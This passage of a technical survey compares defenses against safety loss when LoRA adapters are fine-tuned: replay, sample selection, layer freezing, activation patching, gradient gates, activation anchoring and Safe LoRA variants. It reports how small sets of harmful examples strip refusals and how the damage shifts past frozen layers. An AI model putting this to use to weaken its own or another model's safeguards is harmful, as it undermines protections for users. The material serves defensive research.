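SafeAnchor's composite score was 85.2 after three tasks and 81.6 after five. Its average task score after three tasks was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Most of the benefit came from restricting the updates. The repair step ran only 3 times in 15 rounds of training and added 1.5 points to the final score. However, none of the eight main benchmarks measures over-refusal, which was the main drawback of replay in the other two studies.

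### Leaving out the examples that do most damage

Replay needs a supply of safety examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to preserve safety by leaving out some of the task data. They computed the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes the weights to change. They trained only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median size.

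They trained three models on general instructions, math problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over the four stages. For comparison, it includes training on a random fifth of the data, because training on less data may itself do less damage.

| Model | All data | Random fifth | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
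| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The selected examples did much less damage than random ones in all three models. Compared with training on all the data, average task scores were about the same for Llama and 2 to 4 points higher for the two Qwen models. Training took 1.5 times as long because the system has to compute a separate gradient for each candidate example. Limiting the size of the updates helped far less, reducing Qwen2.5's harmful compliance only to 31.2 percent.

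The examples with the largest gradients were harmless but had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Chat models tend to answer at length, so a one-word target differs sharply from what they would have written. This fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that answers unlike the model's own cause most of the damage.

It also casts doubt on the measurements. Bach and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had found that it often rates single-letter answers as unsafe. Some of the apparent harm could therefore come from models that had learned to give very short answers to everything. A validity check like the one Antonelli and colleagues used would show whether it does.

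The method needs only the user's own data, so it could run on a phone, which is an advantage for personal adapters. But it filters out the examples least like the model's usual answers, and those may be the ones that show how a person writes. If someone wants terse e-mails, the filter might remove the best examples of them. The benchmarks in this experiment measured knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't reveal that loss.

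### When a safety test goes out of date

A temporary update can affect only one answer, because the weights are restored before the next prompt, so safety losses can't accumulate. But testing the restored weights doesn't cover the temporary ones that produce the answer. The provider has to test the procedure by putting harmful requests through the same training steps as users' prompts. The result remains valid until the provider changes the starting weights or the training settings. Small changes can matter. In the experiment by Antonelli and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 4 percent of the requests after five steps and to 16 percent after two.

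Harm from a persistent adapter lasts until someone replaces the adapter, and a test result applies only to the version tested. A service with 1,000 users that updates every adapter weekly produces 52,000 versions a year. Guo, Wu and Yiu needed 4.8 minutes on two A100 processors to test one version with 200 requests. At that speed, testing a year's versions would take about 4,200 hours.

Tracking the model's refusal direction is not a reliable substitute for testing its behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared this direction before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. For Mistral, it fell to 0.74 without replay and to 0.72 with replay of the stored answers. Although the direction changed by almost the same amount in both cases, behavior changed in opposite ways, with the model complying with 69.6 percent of harmful requests without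 replay and 1.0 percent with it.

Each new version also needs to be compared with the original model, not just the previous version. Even with SafeAnchor, the safety score fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points after each of the five tasks. All five versions would have passed a rule allowing a loss of up to 5 points from the previous version, although the total loss was almost 10 points. The third version would have failed the same rule if the loss were measured from the original model.

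A provider could also retrain each adapter from the shared weights on the user's whole history, instead of updating the last version. Safety losses would then not carry over between versions, although each run could still cause new ones. The evidence on how much this would help is mixed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained both models on 5,000 code examples in three successive rounds, which resembles a user who keeps producing the same kind of data. Llama ended at 28.7 percent harmful compliance, about the same as the 30.4 percent after a single round on 5,000 examples. Mistral ended at 69.6 percent, compared with 59.2 percent after one round.

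## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

Testing every version of every adapter is expensive, so a provider would prefer adapters that can't weaken refusal. If refusal depended on identifiable parts of the network, the provider could bar adapters from those parts and let them change everything else. This is easy with LoRA, where freezing a layer just means giving the adapter no matrices there. The provider could also enforce the rule on adapters trained elsewhere by rejecting any file that contains matrices for a barred layer.

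### Evidence that refusal has a location

Researchers have located refusal at several scales, including the single direction in the model's activations described in the first section. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a run of neighboring middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones, such as layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. The paper proposed freezing these layers during fine-tuning, which largely preserved refusal when the training data were ordinary instructions or contained a backdoor.

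Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched among individual weights, which they call neurons. They scored each weight Wᵢⱼ in Llama-2-7B-Chat by

I(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

averaged over a set of examples, where L is the training loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if someone set that weight to zero. They computed it once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions. They then took the weights that scored high for refusals and removed from the list those that also scored high for ordinary instructions.

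The remaining weights made up less than 3 percent of the model. Setting them to zero raised harmful compliance from 0 to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent. Deleting the top-scoring safety weights without this subtraction lowered accuracy to about 35 percent. Safety and general ability therefore share many weights, but a small set seems to matter mainly for safety.

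This looks like an ideal target for freezing. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
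| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only after training on ten examples, and even then the researchers had to freeze about half of the weights to bring the rate down from 53 to 34 percent. These rates are surprisingly high for harmless data. Qi and colleagues measured 16.1 percent after fine-tuning the same model on nearly all of Alpaca. They counted only the most harmful answers, which may explain part of the gap, but the training in the freezing experiment was probably also unusually harsh. With gentler training, freezing might have preserved more of the model's refusal behavior.

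Wei and colleagues' two experiments test different things. Deleting the weights shows that the original model needs them to refuse. It doesn't show that the model will keep refusing as long as those weights stay the same, because changes elsewhere can counteract them.

### Copying clean activations into a damaged model

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test of freezing, in which they froze whole layers instead of scattered weights. They started from the attack described earlier, in which rank-16 adapters trained on a hundred harmful examples removed nearly all refusals from six models. Before freezing anything, they looked for the depth at which the damage takes effect.

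To find it, they ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same tokens. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the request and for every token of the answer. The layers above, which the adapter had also changed, then received clean input. If the damaged model then refuses, the changes above the chosen layer can't be enough on their own to stop it from refusing.

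In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned quite suddenly between layers 12 and 15 (numbered from 0). The refusal rate was at most 5 percent when activations were copied at layer 12, 77 to 91 percent at layer 15, and 90 to 93 percent at layer 18, close to the original model's rate. The researchers define the transition depth as the first tested layer with at least half of the possible recovery. As a control, they copied in activations from a harmless request, which restored almost no refusals, so the recovery doesn't come merely from disturbing the damaged model.

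The other models showed similar jumps, at depths ranging from about halfway up the network in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B to about 80 percent of the way up in Yi-1.5-9B. In all six models, the jump came higher up after training on a hundred harmful examples than after training on the smallest number that had removed refusal. The obvious next step was to freeze every layer up to the jump.

### Refusal disappears anyway

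Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with adapters that could change only the layers above the transition depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, they froze 18 of the 32 layers (0 to 17). Freezing that many layers might weaken an attack simply because fewer parameters remain to train, so they also ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The ranges in the table cover three training runs, and the unsafe ratings come from Llama Guard 3.

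| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal, layers frozen | Refusal, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 0% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 1–4% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 6–7% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
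| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 2–7% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing failed completely as measured by refusals. But Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models. The control showed almost none of this improvement, except in Qwen2.5-14B. The improvement was small in Llama and large in OLMo-2-13B.

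The two measures disagree because many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. With the layers frozen, the share of such answers rose from 7 to 30 percent across the six models. Most were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, one model repeated a request to write a program that steals company data and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical." Cao and colleagues would probably have labeled that answer a deflection. Freezing therefore preserved some safe behavior that a count of refusal phrases misses, but in most of the models, most answers were still unsafe.

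Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The researchers also froze the layers that the "safety layers" paper published for four other models. After training on harmful examples, these models refused at most 19 percent of harmful requests, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well. This shows that the protection doesn't extend to openly harmful training examples, but it doesn't refute the original result, which concerned other training data.

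### The damage moves

Extending the toy layer from the first section shows how an adapter can get around frozen layers. Suppose one layer computes a harmfulness of 0.8 and the next turns it into a refusal score, with a threshold of 0.5. An adapter on the lower layer halves the harmfulness, and the model complies. Copying in the original value of 0.8 restores refusal, so the damage is in the lower layer. If the provider freezes that layer and someone trains a new adapter, the harmfulness stays at 0.8, but the adapter can subtract 0.4 in the upper layer, and the model complies again even though the original diagnosis was correct.

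Lee and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated the copying test on adapters trained with frozen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the transition from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, and copying at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusal. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved the transition to layer 29 or 30.

The transition had to move up somewhat, because the two models are identical in the frozen layers and copying activations there changes nothing. How far it moved past the boundary is more informative, and this was about ten layers in Llama but only two in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B. As the researchers froze more of Llama, up to all but the last four layers, the total size of the update fell to 0.55 times that of the unrestricted attack, but the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times the unrestricted level.

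A test in the opposite direction supports the new location. Copying activations from the restricted Llama adapter into the original model at layers 28, 30 and 31 cut refusal from 93–95 percent to zero. Activations from a harmless adapter left refusal at 70–85 percent.

The attackers in this experiment knew which layers they could change, but they used only ordinary training on those layers, and it was enough. A customer with a hundred harmful examples in their data would get the same result without knowing about the defense.

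Freezing still more layers helped only some models. When an adapter could change just the last layer, Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi refused at most 13 percent of harmful requests, although Qwen's answers were almost never unsafe. OLMo-2-7B kept 66 to 73 percent of its refusals and OLMo-2-13B kept 90 to 96 percent. Letting the adapter change only the lowest four layers was worse, with refusal rates of 0 to 32 percent in all six models, so an adapter can still reduce refusals through the lowest layers when the middle layers are frozen.

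### Where freezing works

Freezing can protect refusals when training includes fewer harmful examples. Five harmful examples were enough to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 0–5 percent when nothing was frozen. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the rate stayed at 91 to 96 percent, compared with 16 to 24 percent in the control. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. OLMo-2-7B kept 95 to 98 percent after twenty-five examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept 21 to 60 percent. In Yi, freezing either end of the network preserved most refusals after ten examples, so it didn't matter much which end was frozen.

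A customer's dataset is more likely to mix a few harmful examples with many harmless ones than to be purely harmful. Lee and colleagues imitated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on a hundred examples, mostly from Alpaca, and varying the fraction that was harmful.

| Harmful fraction | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
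|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5 percent, the model refused most harmful requests with the layers frozen and almost none without freezing. The adapter trained with frozen layers also learned its task. Its average loss on unseen answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, nearly as low as the 1.44 to 1.53 of an unrestricted adapter. For a service that trains adapters on lightly contaminated data, freezing is a worthwhile precaution with little downside, and it makes the adapters smaller.

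It isn't clear how far the result applies to larger datasets. Five percent of a hundred examples is five harmful examples, and Llama with frozen layers also withstood five harmful examples on their own. Because the total was always a hundred, the experiment can't separate the effect of the fraction of harmful examples from the effect of their number. If the number matters, a log of 5,000 messages with only 1 percent harmful content would contain 50 harmful examples, which is probably too many. A filter that caught 90 percent of them would leave five. Filtering and freezing may therefore work better together than either alone, but that needs testing.

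The result also provides little evidence about harmless data. The only test with such data here is by Wei and colleagues, who froze individual weights and saw little benefit after 50 or more examples.

### Is there a safety subspace?

Layers and individual weights may be the wrong units to freeze, because safety could depend on particular combinations of weights spread over the whole model. Several defenses assume that one subspace of the weights (the set of all mixtures of some chosen directions) carries safety. If they are right, a provider could remove the part of each update that falls inside that subspace and keep the rest.

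Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the difference. With the top k directions as the columns of a matrix U, an update Δ splits into two parts:

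Δ = UUᵀΔ + (I − UUᵀ)Δ

The first term lies inside the candidate safety subspace and the second lies outside it. If the subspace were specific to safety, the split should separate an update's harmful effects from its useful ones.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on math problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples and then filtered the updates. As they removed more of an update, harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. In Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 61 to 73 percent and the average harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. Filtering the update down to half of the directions lowered accuracy to 65 percent and the harmfulness score to 1.69. This removed about two thirds of the accuracy gain and a somewhat smaller share of the added harm.

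The top directions had stronger effects than random ones, but on useful and harmful behavior alike. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model learns easily in these directions. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Harmful fine-tuning undoes the behavior that safety training teaches, yet it overlapped most with training on math problems.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one adapters in which the row A, which determines what the adapter reads from its input, was random and fixed. Only the column B, which determines what the adapter writes back into the network, could change. Harmful training still removed the safety behavior in every trial. Random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so there must be a great many ways to cause the same damage. Because B was still trained, however,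 the result shows only that the direction an adapter reads hardly matters.

This is all consistent with the finding that one direction in the activations mediates refusal. Many different weight changes can shift the activations along that direction, just as changing either layer in the toy example could lower the refusal score. A provider can use the direction to decide what to measure, but not to identify a small set of weights to protect.

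Ponkshe and colleagues go too far when they extend their conclusion to activations. They found that activations for harmful and useful requests vary along largely the same main directions, but two groups of points can do that and still be separate, as parallel lines are. Cao and colleagues' linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence about weights is stronger, though it covers only the subspaces they constructed.

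### Changing the coordinates before freezing

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make freezing more selective. They accept that safety is spread over many weights, but argue that this partly depends on how the weights are represented.

If harmful requests always produce the input (1, 1)/√2 in a layer with two inputs, the layer's response to them depends equally on both columns of its weight matrix W. Freezing one column therefore leaves the other free to change the response. Rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along (1, 1)/√2 makes the response depend only on the first column of the rotated matrix. Freezing that column then fixes the response, while training can still use the second column for something else.

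WSR-Tune collects the activations that enter each layer when the model refuses harmful requests. It finds their main directions, puts them in a matrix U, and replaces the layer's weight matrix W with W̃ = WU. It then scores every entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient on refusal examples, freezes the top 10 percent, and trains the rest on the customer's task.

After ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task, a version of Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues had safety-tuned complied with 53.8 percent of harmful requests, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10 percent of the weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 34.0 percent, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4 percent. WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.7 percent with 10 percent frozen.

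The advantage was smaller in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on math problems gave 20.8 percent harmful compliance. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates reduced that to 9.2 percent, and WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.9 percent. The change of coordinates thus added only 2.3 points of protection, and math accuracy fell from 40.4 to 39.0 percent. Freezing 1 percent of the entries worked as well as freezing 10 percent, perhaps because the most important entries are that few. But the new coordinates also change how training distributes its updates, and a run with nothing frozen would show how much of the benefit comes from that.

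The method suits a provider that trains adapters for honest customers, and Kim and colleagues have adapted it to LoRA. In Lee and colleagues' models, the damage moved into the unfrozen layers. Kim and colleagues' main experiments contain no harmful training data, so they don't show whether the damage would also move into the unfrozen entries.

### Blocking the updates from harmful examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) protect an added component instead of existing weights. They consider a developer who releases a model with most of its weights open to training, but with a small gate after the last layer that users can't remove. The gate lets harmful examples pass through the model but stops them from changing the weights below.

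The gate uses a fixed matrix W that picks out directions in which the activations of known harmful examples have almost no component. For an activation vector h, it computes the ratio

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

If the ratio r is below a threshold, the gate sets the gradient to zero and the layers below learn nothing from that example. Suppose activations have two components and harmful examples activate almost only the first, so W keeps only the second. A harmful example with h = (3, 0.01) then has a ratio of about 0.003, and a harmless one with h = (3, 2) has a ratio of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.01, the gate would block the gradient from the harmful example and let the gradient from the harmless one through.

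The theoretical version of the gate needs no threshold. It multiplies h by the number hWhᵀ, which makes the gradient vanish when hW is zero, and another layer then undoes the multiplication to keep the model's answers the same. But a layer followed by its exact inverse passes gradients through unchanged, so in practice the threshold has to block them. The defense therefore depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker can't train around the gate.

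The researchers attacked Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful examples. Without the gate, harmful compliance rose from 1–7 percent to 21.5–78 percent. With the gate, compliance did not change in any of the six cases. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the developer had calibrated the gate on the attacker's own examples and training changed only layers below it. Those layers can't change if the gate blocks every example.

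On two of the datasets, the gate let all the harmless examples through. On the third, which was harder, it blocked 21 percent of the harmless examples for Qwen and 31 percent for Llama. Huang and colleagues also continued training on data unlike the calibration set. At a low learning rate the gate still blocked all the harmful examples, but at a high one it ended up blocking none.

On a hosted service, the provider already controls training, so the gate amounts to a data filter that uses activations instead of text. It could catch harmful examples that a text filter misses, but it wouldn't stop harmless data from eroding refusal, because it lets that data through by design. It also has no effect on an adapter that a customer uploads, because it acts only during training.

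### Anchoring the final activations

Lu and colleagues argue that a defense should constrain the one place through which every answer must pass. A model chooses each token by comparing its final activations h with a vector wₜ for every possible token t:

score(t) = h · wₜ

Whatever route the damage takes through the layers, it must change h in order to replace the first word of a refusal. The method therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

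L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h(x′) − h_original(x′)‖²

The average covers a few harmful requests x′, called anchors, which the provider chooses. The vector h(x′) is the final activation vector at the end of the request in the model being trained, and h_original(x′) is the same vector in the original model. The provider doesn't need the customer's data or a list of sensitive weights, but it must run the training itself. This fits a service that trains per-user adapters from uploaded records.

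The researchers trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with 10 percent harmful examples in the data. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, a moderation model rated an average of 70.7 percent of answers to harmful requests as harmful. The average was 5.7 percent with eight anchors, which left average task performance unchanged, and 25.1 percent with the constraint on output tokens that Qi, Panda and colleagues had proposed. When the researchers raised the share of harmful examples to 30 percent on one of the tasks, the anchored model's rate was only 7.3 percent. Freezing layers had worked only with a much smaller share of harmful examples.

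A single anchor worked almost as well as eight. Lu and colleagues attribute this to harmful requests lying close together in the original model's final activations. Holding one in place tends to hold its neighbors too, while ordinary requests lie further away and can move.

With the same penalty at lower layers, harmful answers remained at 76.8 percent for layer 2 and 55.9 percent for layer 30. The figure fell to 5.8 percent only when the penalty was at layer 32, the last layer. This agrees well with the freezing experiments, where training also used whatever layers remained above the protected point.

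The penalty directly controls only the first token of an answer, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found safety training to be concentrated, so an adaptive attack might target later tokens. The main experiments include a backdoor, which the method largely blocked, but no attack designed to get around the anchors. They also always mix in some harmful data, so how the method performs when training on a customer's purely harmless records is still unknown. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's similar penalty worked on harmless tasks, but it covered both harmless and harmful requests, which probably helped prevent over-refusal. Lu and colleagues anchor only harmful requests, and their task scores wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

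## Correcting an adapter after training: Safe LoRA and its successors

A service that accepts uploaded adapters, or already stores thousands of them, can't add penalties or gates to their training, so it has to correct the finished files. This takes a few matrix multiplications and no customer data, so a provider could do it after every update. The best-known method is Safe LoRA, from 2024, and much of the later work modifies it or proposes alternatives.

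### How Safe LoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained chat version, layer by layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The columns of V span the output directions that chat and safety training changed. The method treats these directions as safe and uses the standard projection matrix to find the part of an update that lies in them:

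Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If the adapter changes the layer by ΔW, that part is ĈΔW. Safe LoRA then measures how closely the update agrees with its own projection:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. The corrected adapter is no larger than before, because ĈBA can be stored as the two thin matrices ĈB and A.

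Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, so each of its matrices is a column of two numbers. Safety training changed the weights by V = (0, 0.5), which affects only the second output. The projection keeps the second number of any update and sets the first to zero.

| Adapter's update | Projection | Similarity | Result with τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.24 | replaced by (0, 1) |
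| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.80 | unchanged |
| (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | 1.00 | unchanged |

The update in the last row exactly cancels the safety training, yet it passes with a perfect similarity score. The score depends on whether an update lies in the directions that safety training changed, not on whether it strengthens or reverses that change. Safe LoRA can therefore work only if harmful updates lie mostly outside those directions.

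In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2. This formula also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. In the example, it turns (4, 1) into (0, 0.5), which is half as large as the exact projection. Some of the benefit could therefore come from shrinking the adapter rather than from changing its direction.

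The exact formula corrects nothing if V is square and invertible, as the difference between two trained matrices usually is, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix. Hsu and colleagues found that the exact version still reduced harm, so rounding errors or a nearly singular V probably played a part.

### The original results

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase rose from 3.0 to 95.8 percent, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0 percent. The model's score for general conversation fell from 6.31 to 4.54 out of 10, then returned to 6.34 with Safe LoRA. The researchers had corrected every layer, and both figures ended almost exactly where they began, so deleting the adapter would have done about as well.

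A more useful test trained the adapter on the hundred harmful examples plus 1,000 dialogue summaries, so that it also learned a skill worth keeping. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA corrected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 45.5 to 8.8 percent, while the summaries' word overlap with reference texts fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 percent, still far above the original model's 34 percent.

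Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed corrections to about 35 percent of its adapted matrices, compared with 11 percent for Llama-2. The corrections reduced Llama-3's harmful compliance from 20.6 to 10.3 percent and its overlap score from 49.4 to 49.0. The right threshold therefore depends on the model, and correcting more layers generally reduces task performance further. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may be able to get around it.

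### SaLoRA: a fixed filter during training

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) object that Safe LoRA is sensitive to its settings and requires a base model, which the user may not have. Their method adds a fixed filter to the adapter before training. To build it, they run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and find the main directions U of each layer's output. The adapter then contributes (I − UUᵀ)BAx instead of BAx, which removes the part of its output that lies along U.

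SaLoRA does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA, removing the part of an update that lies in its safety-related directions, where Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies in its own. Safe LoRA finds these directions from weights and SaLoRA finds them from activations, so both methods could work. But it is hard to justify both with one simple account of a safety subspace, and Ponkshe and colleagues found little evidence of such a subspace in the weights.

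After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 23.7 percent of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA, 15.7 percent with Safe LoRA and 3.5 percent with SaLoRA. The comparison somewhat favors SaLoRA because the test requests came from AdvBench, a repetitive dataset that also supplied the prompts for SaLoRA's filter.

The filter did not reduce task performance overall. In a separate experiment, average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 62.9 percent with SaLoRA and 59.2 percent with ordinary LoRA, though one test accounted for more than half of the difference. SaLoRA's advantage depended on starting the adapter from values computed from the customer's data, and with the usual starting values it did worse than ordinary LoRA.

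SaLoRA's special initialization also doubles the adapter's storage in a multi-tenant service. SaLoRA subtracts the adapter's initial contribution from the shared weights so that the model begins training unchanged. The service can't alter those weights for one customer, so it has to store the subtraction in the adapter instead, which doubles the adapter's rank. SaLoRA also can't repair an adapter that has already been trained.

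### SPLoRA: removing whole layers of the adapter

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, work on finished adapters but delete the suspicious layers instead of projecting them. SPLoRA computes the distance between each layer's update and its projection:

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

P is the same projection as Ĉ, so the doubt about invertible matrices applies here too. The method subtracts the average distance from each layer's distance, rescales the result, and removes the ten layers with the highest scores. The average and the scaling are the same for every layer, so these are the ten layers with the largest distances. This still differs from Safe LoRA's choice, because a large update can have a large distance even when its similarity is high.

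SPLoRA reduced harmful compliance from 25.3 to 6.9 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on dialogue summaries mixed with a hundred harmful examples, while the summary score fell from 31.0 to 30.9. Safe LoRA reduced compliance to 8.6 percent, with a summary score of 29.2. Results were worse for Gemma-7B, where harmful compliance fell from 70.5 to 25.6 percent, still well above the original 9.3 percent.

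Deleting more layers didn't help. With 20 layers removed, Llama-2's harmful compliance was 8.6 percent and its summary score was 28.5. This is odd, since removing the whole adapter would restore the original model's 5.2 percent. The differences in safety are small and may be due to chance.

### CSULoRA: the nearest safe update

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that projection and deletion discard too much of what the adapter has learned. Its method looks for a new update that stays close to the old one but has less weight in doubtful directions.

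Like Safe LoRA, the method begins with the difference V between the aligned and base models. For both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, it keeps only the directions that account for 95 percent of V's energy (the sum of its squared entries), which avoids the problem with the exact projection. Each update then splits into four blocks: one in the alignment directions on both sides, two in them on one side only, and one in them on neither side.

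CSULoRA chooses the new update Δ to minimize

½‖Δ − Δ₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖Δ_b‖²

where Δ₀ is the original update, Δ_b is the part of Δ in block b, and the sum covers the three blocks that are not fully aligned. The solution keeps the fully aligned block and multiplies every other block by 1/(1 + λ_b). The penalty is

λ_b = E_b / (E_aligned + 0.05 E_total)

with E for the energy of a block or of the whole update. Suppose the fully aligned block has an energy of 20 and a single other block has 80. Then λ is 80/25, or 3.2, and the method shrinks the second block to 24 percent of its size. If the fully aligned block were empty and one other block held everything, only about 5 percent of the update would remain.

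The researchers trained adapters on 20,000 examples of following precise instructions, of which 5 percent were harmful. Harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-3B rose from 2.7 to 60.6 percent, and CSULoRA cut it to 1.7 percent. The adapter also raised the model's instruction-following score from 73.6 to 83.0, but CSULoRA lowered it to 79.2, erasing about 40 percent of the gain. On Gemma-3-4B, the correction did not lower the score.

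### The same methods on other models

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tested the older methods on their adapters.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B, task score | Gemma-3-4B, harmful compliance | Gemma-3-4B, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7% | 73.6 | 2.5% | 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0 | 48.9% | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 4.0% | 85.1 |
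| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2 | 50.2% | 86.8 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6 | 54.6% | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 1.4% | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma but not at all on Llama. SPLoRA and SaLoRA left both models unsafe, although each method had done well in its own paper. The comparison may be unfair to them, because the researchers used default settings instead of tuning the older methods for the new models. For instance, they gave SaLoRA only 64 safety examples. Yet a provider with a new model would also start with the defaults, and couldn't tell from the task scores which repairs had failed.

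Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who had no stake in Safe LoRA, tested it on harmless data. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they picked the most accurate adapter with Safe LoRA and the most accurate without it. Each cell of the table shows the difference Safe LoRA made, in percentage points, first to task accuracy and then to the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
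|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1 / −4.0 | −8.0 / −2.5 | −1.0 / −5.9 | −0.8 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 / −3.8 | −4.1 / +3.1 | 0.0 / −1.3 | −0.1 / +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +6.3 / −1.5 | +1.5 / −5.8 | −1.0 / −43.0 | −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.8 / −1.2 | −1.8 / +4.0 | +0.8 / −17.1 | −0.4 / +1.1 |

Unsafe answers became clearly less common in ten combinations and more common in four. The two large improvements on ARC are weak evidence about refusal, since many of the "unsafe" answers there were single letters that the judge had misread. Safe LoRA did reduce this loss of coherence, which is useful in itself. The correction usually lowered the Llama models' accuracy but sometimes raised that of the Qwen models.

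These differences may not come from the projection alone, because the most accurate adapter with Safe LoRA could have a different rank or number of training epochs from the most accurate one without it. Still, a customer would choose an adapter in much the same way, by accuracy.

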